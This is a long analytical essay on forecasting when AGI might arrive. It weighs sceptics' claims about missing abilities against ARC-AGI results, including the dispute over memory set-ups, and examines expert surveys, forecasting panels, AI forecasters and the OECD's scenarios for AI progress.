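In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000 and gives specific reasons, mainly that AI learns far too slowly. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned from records of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. Even a professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice.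 On these figures, people learn the game over 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar did.

A system that learns slowly can make up for it with more data, but there is little data on many skills. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for example, and companies negotiate in private. More data also doesn't help much when a situation changes. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar's results levelled off because its opponents met it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses, while it learned nothing from them. Bouchard argues that most jobs are like this, especially research.

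*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names three abilities that current methods don't supply. The first is continual learning, which current models lack because developers fix their weights before release. The second is hierarchical planning, or breaking a goal such as getting some bread into smaller ones, down to stepping over the cat on the way to the kitchen. The third is learning from video as effectively as language models learn from text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has also long argued that a system trained to predict words won't learn enough about how the physical world behaves, and that it needs an internal model of that world that it can plan with.

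Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also thinks language models lack world models. A world model here is an internal record of what exists and how it can change, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard and the moves the rules allow. In October 2025, Marcus welcomed the view of Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, that AGI was about a decade away. That view is much less pessimistic than Bouchard's. Someone can believe that important ingredients are missing and still expect researchers to find them within ten years.

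Bouchard and Erdil agree that today's learning algorithms are worse than the brain's. If developers had an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person, the shortage of therapy transcripts would hardly matter, because trainee therapists also see very few. The two writers disagree about how soon anyone will find such an algorithm and whether compute can make up for the lack of one.

On compute, Bouchard relies on the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates that getting another improvement as large as the one between GPT generations from reinforcement learning would take a million times Grok 4's total training compute and five years of the world's electricity. Bouchard calls this physically impossible. The estimate assumes a fixed training method, but methods have been improving. David Mathers, a forecaster who replied to the post, pointed out that much of the recent progress came from better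 algorithms, and that nobody has calculated how much compute AGI would need. Ord's figures are a good argument against relying on more reinforcement learning of the 2025 kind, but they don't rule out better ways to train.

The odds of 1 in 1,000 are harder to defend than the argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2032 if Bouchard's reasoning is wrong, and none if it is right. To reach 1 in 1,000, a forecaster would have to be 99% sure of the reasoning. Someone who was 90% sure should say 1 in 100. Mathers, who also doubts that AGI will come soon, similarly complained that Bouchard gave no weight to other experts' views.

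### Mistakes that look like missing abilities

Foolish mistakes can come from a weak version of an ability as well as from its absence, though sceptics often cite them as evidence of a missing ingredient. Marcus argued that GPT-3's mistakes on a set of questions showed it had no model of the world. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander put the same questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a tiny sample, but five-year-olds generally reason worse than adults, and nobody thinks they lack a part of the brain that adults have.

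A solver can also fail a long puzzle despite knowing the method, because each move is another chance to make a mistake. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* discusses research at Apple in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of classic puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The article concludes that these models can't reliably reason beyond the kinds of problem they trained on. But the shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. A solver that knew the method perfectly and wrote down each move with 99.9% accuracy would complete all of them correctly about 36% of the time. With 15 discs, which take 32,767 moves, it would almost never succeed.

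A better test would be to check where the errors start. If a model has learned the method but makes occasional errors, its first mistake should be about equally likely at any move. If it never learned the method, it should go wrong early or break the rules repeatedly. Researchers could also ask the model for a short program that solves the puzzle, which would test whether it has learned the method without requiring thousands of correct moves in a row.

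### What a fair test requires

To be testable, a claim that current methods lack something should name the missing ingredient, a task that requires it, and a date when current methods will still be failing at that task.

The hardest part of testing such a claim is choosing the task, because systems often succeed without the ability it was meant to require. Chess seemed to require general intelligence until programs won by searching enormous numbers of positions. Whoever proposes a task should explain why a system couldn't pass by memorising similar examples or trying every option.

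"Current methods" also needs a definition. If a developer gives a language model a notes file that lets it remember last week's work, one person will say that scaling has succeeded and another that developers have added the missing ingredient. Unless they agree beforehand whether such additions count as current methods, both can claim to have been right.

Critics sometimes make the terms of such tests too demanding. After GPT-6 Astra came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and Marcus objected that he had given no evidence and no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts this objection but accuses him of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI, then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, some of which look more like superhuman ability. A bet with specific requirements is still far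 easier to judge than a general claim that AI doesn't understand. But if a system met nine of the ten, forecasters would learn more from those nine results than from who won the bet.

### ARC-AGI, a test of adapting to new problems

The AI researcher François Chollet has made a serious attempt to build a fair test. He argues that the industry's focus on ever-larger models blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. In 2019 he published ARC-AGI, which measures how efficiently a system learns something new. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, which takes a person about 30 seconds. Every task uses a different rule, so memorising earlier answers shouldn't help.

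For years, larger language models barely improved on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. At that rate, a score of 75% would have taken more than 50 years. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. It had trained on the public practice tasks, but the test tasks were new to it.

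Sceptics and optimists could both claim support from this result. Chollet had said that pretraining alone would not produce adaptation to new problems, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models without reasoning still did poorly on the first version in March 2026. (Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.) So pretraining did lack an ingredient, but developers supplied it seven months after GPT-4o came out, by training language models to reason. Correctly identifying what a method lacks is therefore very little help in predicting how long the gap will last.

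Version 2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per task. The best entries in the foundation's yearly competitions, which limit computing power, scored 55.5% on version 1 in 2024 and 24% on version 2 in 2025, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

The foundation came to suspect that leading models had learned these tests too well. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar tasks and then train it on its own correct solutions. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model used the benchmark's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material. High scores on the first two versions are therefore weaker evidence of adaptation than they seemed,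 although the model might have solved the tasks without that training.

### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Before release, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment as the new abilities that the games would require. The foundation had therefore named the abilities and the task in advance, but not a date.

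The scoring rewards efficient learning. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is roughly

score = (h/a)²

The score is the square of the ratio of the person's actions to the system's, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. The foundation stops a run after five times as many actions as the person took, so a system with partial understanding can still score near zero. Squaring also makes progress look more sudden, because halving the number of actions quadruples the score.

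When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

When version 3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the games that the foundation keeps private for testing commercial models. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up.

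### The dispute over set-ups

The foundation's standard set-up gives every model the same simple interface. OpenAI complained in July that this made its models forget. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from its record of moves and brief notes. Once the record got too long, the software also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used automatic summaries instead of deleting old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

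The foundation then tested Astra both ways, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the memory features than at the highest setting without them. Much of the apparent inability to learn from experience came from software that discarded that experience.

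TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% when the two models had different set-ups. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

The higher score is more relevant, however, to the question of what current methods lack. It better measures Astra's capability, and human testers keep their train of thought between moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the memory software proprietary and says rival developers can't use it. But TNW notes that OpenAI offers these features to any developer, and that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to completing every level with software Nvidia built itself.

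The foundation has good reason to be wary of special software. In its early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without such software, but 97.1% with software that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. The researchers had evidently supplied the insight. General memory features contain no information about the games, so Astra's score with them doesn't raise the same doubt.

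### What Astra's result says about the missing ingredients

With the memory features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to solve the games, and acknowledges that this was wrong. It says Astra met version 3's standard, building a model of each game and pursuing goals without instructions.

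This is strong evidence against the claim that systems based on language models can't adapt to unfamiliar problems from little experience. It also weakens the argument from AlphaStar, because Astra learned each game in fewer moves than most people, even though it needed an enormous amount of training before it saw the games. A system that learns slowly in training can still learn quickly in use, which matters more for many jobs.

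OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can rule out that Astra practised on thousands of similar games. The foundation tried to guard against this by making the private games very different from the public ones. As a further check, *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) suggests varying a task in controlled ways to see whether the system carries over the right idea and revises its beliefs when the evidence changes. For example, researchers could reverse one rule halfway through a game. A system that had memorised that kind of game should keep following the old rule for longer than one that was adjusting to the results.

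Efficiency also depends on what we count. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while human testers were paid about $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each one finished. The games are also small worlds with fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard when it refused to call Astra AGI.

Marcus found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models, according to gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, which quotes him. He also thought Astra looked impressive and noted reports that it was a genuine advance. Astra did invent a compact notation for each game, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves, which supports his claim that such models are useful. But according to the ARC Prize report, Astra made up this notation while playing, rather than relying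 on a separate component built by engineers. This suggests that a language model can also learn to build symbolic world models through training.

### The record of sceptical claims

The claims in this section that had a clear outcome, or will have one, are a mixed record for the sceptics.

| Claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computers can do only what programmers can write rules for (Frey and Osborne, 2013) | Failed |
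| Pretraining alone will not produce adaptation to new problems (Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*) | Held: such models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 |
| GPT-5 will keep the known faults of language models (Marcus, 2025) | Held at release: it still broke the rules of chess |
| No language model has had a correct new idea in any field, and far more scaling may not change that (Bouchard, 2025) | Failed in mathematics within a year |
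| AI will need many more actions than people to solve new games (ARC Prize, before March 2026) | Failed in September 2026 |
| AGI is about a decade away (Karpathy, 2025) | Open |
| The chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is below 0.1% (Bouchard, 2025) | Open |

The two claims that held were about a particular method or the next model. Those that failed were broader claims about what computers or AI systems in general could not do. This makes sense, because a critic can closely examine an existing method but not one that nobody has invented. Seven claims are too few to establish a rule, though, and people are more likely to remember a sceptic's embarrassing failure than a correct prediction that little would change.

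Bouchard had made an exception for ARC-AGI, calling it perhaps the only benchmark that provides any evidence about progress towards AGI. Someone who held that view in November 2025 should have been noticeably less confident by September 2026, though not necessarily convinced that AGI was close.

Continual learning is now the most useful missing ingredient to test, because games that last minutes don't test the learning that happens over years in a job. Notes and summaries let Astra remember a game, but they may not be enough to turn a newcomer into an expert. A company could give an agent the same job for three months, with no limits on the notes it keeps. The company would then compare the agent's work with that of a fresh copy without the notes to measure how much the agent had improved, and compare that improvement with a new employee's over the same period. A sceptic could predict that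 through 2028 the agent will improve less than half as much as the employee. If the agent improved at least as much as the employee, the fact that weights stay fixed after release would no longer be a good reason to expect a long delay.

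## Using the forecasts of experts and panels

People who disagree about missing ingredients usually disagree about dates as well, and several organisations collect their forecasts. A forecaster who has already made an estimate can use these forecasts to look for evidence they missed. The central dates published in 2026 range from 2027 to 2098, but many of them are for different events.

### What each forecast predicts

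AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It released its latest results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. They answered in the same month that o3 first scored highly on ARC-AGI, before nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026.

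The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The website Metaculus combines predictions that anyone can submit. The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The group's newest forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

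| Who answered, and when | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | For any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
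| Panel superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes a conversation test, a school maths exam, a language puzzle test and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

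The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event the AI Futures Project forecasts could happen inside one company before any such product is on sale.

The 2050 date is also easy to misquote, because it is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. If it does, the experts put a 25% chance on it arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

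Metaculus defines its events specifically enough for an outsider to check, but the date can depend on one odd requirement. A system could do most office work and still not qualify because nobody had tested it on the required video game or connected it to a robot.

The different definitions don't explain the whole spread. Someone who expects AI to replace the best AI researchers in 2027 probably wouldn't expect it to take until 2050 to master accountancy. Sarma and colleagues find that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

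### How wording moves the answer

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how much wording can matter. The median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The gap was still 56 years in the next survey, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran that survey don't know why it is so large.

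As AI Impacts defines it, the occupations question is only about when machines "could be built" to do the work. Both questions are therefore about what is technically possible, and neither date can be dismissed as a forecast of something else. Readers often mistake the occupations question for one about employers adopting AI, and Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

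The form of a question can affect people's forecasts of the same event. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the probability that machines would reach a milestone by a given year, and others for the year in which the probability would reach a given level. Consistent people would give the same probability curve either way. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes in framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. Forecasters can check their own consistency by answering both forms a few days apart and looking for the reason if the answers disagree.

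A question about what other people will say is even harder to interpret. In its first surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first presented as a probability. It corrected the wording after readers objected (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*). The share of panelists expected to choose a scenario can be very different from the scenario's probability. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid, would also answer 23%.

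A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), adds that even the slow option described systems close to AGI. People who expected much less had no matching option, so someone who answered "slow" could have expected either rapid change by ordinary standards or hardly any change.

When AGI is defined more loosely, some researchers say it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The sample is small, but the gap between these answers and 2050 is far too large to be mainly due to chance. More than half of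 the researchers also thought that AGI would need a fundamental discovery.

### Checking forecasts against results

Forecasts of distant events can't be scored yet, but the same people also make short-term forecasts. The panel predicted what the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the general public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

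The experts forecast growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours over the remaining 8.4 months. That is about 1.2 doublings, which implies one every seven months, METR's older long-run rate. At AISI's later figure of 4.2 months per doubling, the forecast would have been 6 hours, after two doublings.

The forecast missed partly because of the delay between training and publication. METR published the new result only 18 days after the survey opened, so the model almost certainly existed when the survey opened.

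The experts' answer to a second question looks even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. If the horizon doubled every 4.2 months from 3.1 hours in May, it would pass eight hours around the end of October 2026. The trend may have slowed, but it would have to slow a great deal for the horizon to take until 2030 to reach eight hours.

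These misses are part of a pattern. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A few months later, OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result.

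One such surprise proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Alexander reports that some experts doubt there is a problem. The misses are also connected. If one new training method speeds up progress everywhere, twenty forecasts can fail together, and counting them as independent mistakes exaggerates the evidence. The better reason for concern is that the errors have gone in the same direction for several years.

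Earlier forecasts did not all err this way. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked 352 researchers about 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their forecasts about six years later, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, and judged the overall result "just right". The same group's median date for machines that could do every task was 2061, and later surveys gave 2059, 2047 and 2042. People can apparently judge the next few years reasonably well and still have little idea about the next few decades.

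The steady movement toward earlier dates is a sign of error. A good forecast already accounts for what the forecaster expects to learn, so the next revision should be about equally likely to go either way. If a forecaster can predict that the next survey will give an earlier date, the current date is too late. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there have been only three revisions and different people answered each time.

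### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did, largely because it assumed that AI would help AI research less before that point. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's head, had moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

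One of his reasons was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years of work to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, without any new measurement of the trend. Yet going from the 1.5-hour horizon of April 2026 to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes just over ten doublings, which would take until autumn 2029 at that rate. His date of mid-2028 therefore seems to depend on growth speeding up.

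The group later called these uncertainties "huge weaknesses" of its method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which time horizon, if any, would correspond to full automation. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up, so that going from 1.5 times as fast to 2 times as fast counts as a doubling, and extend that trend until it reaches the level of full automation. This method doesn't require choosing a time horizon, but it does require an accurate estimate of the current speed-up, which developers have been poor at judging.

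The project also graded AI 2027 against events. It first found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. An event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen around May 2028 at 65% of the pace, or in December 2027 at 75%. The project graded itself and chose which quantities to count, but it had little reason to invent a grade that showed its best-known work running late.

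In November the group concluded that one part of the scenario was happening ahead of schedule. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8), which is five months ahead of AI 2027. Both grades can be right, since general progress can be behind the scenario while AI's contribution to research is ahead of it.

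The second grade is much less certain. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be between 1.2 and 2.4 times. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors in its modelling, though it thinks they are unlikely to change the main conclusion. In August, Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecast has moved a long way in three months and will probably move again.

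### Who makes the forecasts

For its survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. A low response rate distorts the results most when people with one opinion are more likely to answer. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring. A bigger problem is that leading AI companies now publish less, so their staff, who see unreleased models, are probably under-represented.

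Those staff also stand to gain from investors' optimism, though a company that wants looser rules may prefer officials to expect slow progress. Independent groups have interests too. The AI Futures Project's reputation is tied to AI 2027, and survey organisers can build their own concerns into the questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that the 2025 survey it reviews helps to track something like the AI 2027 worldview. These interests are a reason to want agreement between people with different interests, though they don't make a forecast wrong.

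People who build AI know a great deal about why a method works, but the date of a future ability also depends on budgets, chip factories and discoveries that other people have yet to make. They also get little practice at forecasting, because a researcher who predicts AGI in 20 years may wait that long to learn whether the prediction was right, while a weather forecaster finds out within a day. Some of the field's founders expected success within a couple of decades. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites an account that John McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years. The dates predicted by McCarthy's generation were far too early, and those predicted by researchers in the past decade have mostly been too late, so we can't correct expert forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

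The psychologist Philip Tetlock found something similar in politics. He collected experts' predictions from the 1980s onwards, and the specialists did barely better than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He later identified superforecasters, who had better habits, and he is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute. On the eight-hour question, the superforecasters' date was closer to the recent trend than the experts'. But expecting things to stay roughly as they are, a habit that works well in politics, may work badly when the measured quantity doubles every few months.

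Each group is most useful on the subjects it knows about. A developer's staff can say what the next model already does, and superforecasters can say how often announced plans run late. Neither group has a good enough record at forecasting ten years ahead to justify deferring to it.

### Combining several forecasts

An average of several forecasts is usually more accurate than the forecast of one person picked at random, because some individual errors cancel out. The forecasts must be about the same event and the same date, so we can't average 2027 and 2050 from the table above.

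Suppose three people give a 10%, 30% and 60% chance that AI will be able to do a certain job by 2030. The ordinary mean is 33%. The alternative is to pool the odds:

O = (O₁ × O₂ × O₃)^(1/3)

Each O is p/(1 − p), so the three odds are 0.11, 0.43 and 1.5. Their product is 0.071, and its cube root is 0.41. Converting that back to a probability with O/(1 + O) gives 29%.

The two methods differ most when somebody is nearly certain. If the first person had said 0.1%, as Bouchard does about AGI by 2032, the mean would fall only to 30%, but the pooled odds would give 8%. A single answer of zero makes the pooled result zero. Pooling odds is reasonable when each person has good grounds for confidence, but the ordinary mean is safer when one of them may be wrong about how the world works, as is often the case with AI.

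How much weight we give each forecaster can matter more than how we average the forecasts. If the people who said 10% and 30% work together and rely on the same chart, we might give each of them half the weight of the third person. The pooled odds then give 36% instead of 29%, which is a bigger change than switching to the ordinary mean would make. Forecasters in this field often rely on the same evidence. Many people shortened their timelines in November 2026 after reading METR's report on Anthropic, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to many. Even so, they drew different conclusions from the report. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks it likely.

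### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts. According to Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, the best ones match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. These are mostly specialised systems from start-ups, and general models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Using AI saves a lot of money and time, because hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

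The main evidence is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Harford gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general models. Someone who always says 50% scores 50, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 100. Harford's examples fit the formula

score = 100 × (1 − √B)

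where B is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Omniscience, which Harford considers a lot better than a score of 68.9, is not a realistic standard. Suppose every question were about an event with a true chance of 90%. A perfect forecaster would say 90% each time and average a Brier score of 0.09, which converts to 70 points. Nobody could expect to do better without knowing the future, so a score near 69 may leave little room for improvement on some sets of questions.

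The near-tie is less certain than it looks, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but by its own account the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. In the AI systems' favor, a reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* notes that the human figure is the median of a crowd, which is harder to match than one person's forecast.

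Contests on identical questions avoid the first problem. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd among 1,130 human entrants, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). That is in the top 3%, but most entrants answered few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them, 33rd place is below the middle. Stronger systems have since done better, and Alexander cites the Metaculus Cup as one place where AI now matches the best people. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that summaries of this research make superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than they are. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that the full survey is better evidence than the summary.

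In tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if some other event occurs, than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters and that they expected a better measurement within months.

A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. Suppose we ask how capable AI will be at the end of 2027 if governments pause the largest training runs that year. Governments are more likely to order a pause if AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so the correct answer might be "more capable than without a pause", even though the pause itself slows progress. To estimate the effect of the pause, a forecaster has to compare cases that were alike before any pause. An AI system could work through many such cases, since ten yes-or-no factors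 give only 1,024 combinations. To test the resulting estimates, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

Forecasts of scientific progress are weaker still. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on questions drawn from 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 picked the right way of achieving an advance from four options 79% of the time. When asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

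This result measures more than foresight. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% even on advances published before its training data ended, when it could in principle have known the answer. The questions are very specific, and the false versions differ from the true ones by a detail. A model may answer wrongly because it never learned the finding, or because it can't tell the two versions apart.

All six models also predicted later dates than the true ones. GPT-5.4's predictions were typically six and a half months late, and it predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid drugs that researchers published in December 2025. Wu and colleagues treat this as a systematic bias, but their choice of events would produce some of the lateness even without a bias, because every event on their list had happened by March 2026. If a model predicts an advance for 2025 and it still hasn't happened, that mistake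 is not in the data, so predictions that were too early mostly go uncounted. A fairer test would ask models now to predict dates for a list of possible advances, and would later count the ones that never arrived.

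## From capability forecasts to a range of outcomes

None of these forecasters, human or machine, is reliable enough for a government to plan around a single date. Planners usually work with scenarios instead, which describe several ways the future could go. Scenarios make people think through futures they consider unlikely. But choosing between policies also requires some idea of how likely each future is, and of what people would do with the AI systems in it.

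### The OECD's four scenarios

In a paper for the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for the level AI might reach by mid-2030, using evidence up to October 2025. They score each scenario on nine abilities, including creativity, with a score of 5 meaning roughly human level. Metacognition, a system's ability to check and correct its own reasoning, is the closest of the nine to autonomy, because an agent that doesn't notice its mistakes needs somebody to supervise it.

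| Scenario | Creativity (3 in late 2024) | Metacognition (2 in late 2024) | What people still do | Software tasks completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 3 | 2 | Write detailed prompts, supply context, review the work | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | 3 | 3 | Set clearly defined tasks, review important decisions | 2 days |
| Progress continues | 4 | 4 | Set the general direction and limits | 24 days |
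| Progress accelerates | 5 | 5 | Collaborate where necessary, while systems pursue and revise broad goals | Over a month |

Creativity and autonomy don't have to improve together. If progress slows, metacognition gains a full point and creativity less than one, so assistants could work for days but would rarely produce an original idea. In a variant called "Forgetful AI", both reach level 4, but systems still can't retain what they learn on the job.

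Hobbs and colleagues give a historical precedent for each scenario. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Discoveries of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially. These cases show that technologies can follow any of the four paths, but they don't show which one AI will follow.

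To get the task lengths, the researchers started with a software time horizon of 137 minutes that doubled every seven months. In the first scenario, it doubles once more and stops. In the others, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, the same time, or 10% less. The researchers call the 10% relatively arbitrary. The accelerated scenario would arrive in 2034 if each doubling took 3% less time than the last, and in 2027 if each took 30% less.

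The days in the table are also 24-hour days rather than working days, because the researchers define a month as 43,830 minutes, which is about 30.4 days of 24 hours. Their 24 days are therefore 576 hours, or about three and a half months of full-time work, and their two days are more than a full-time working week.

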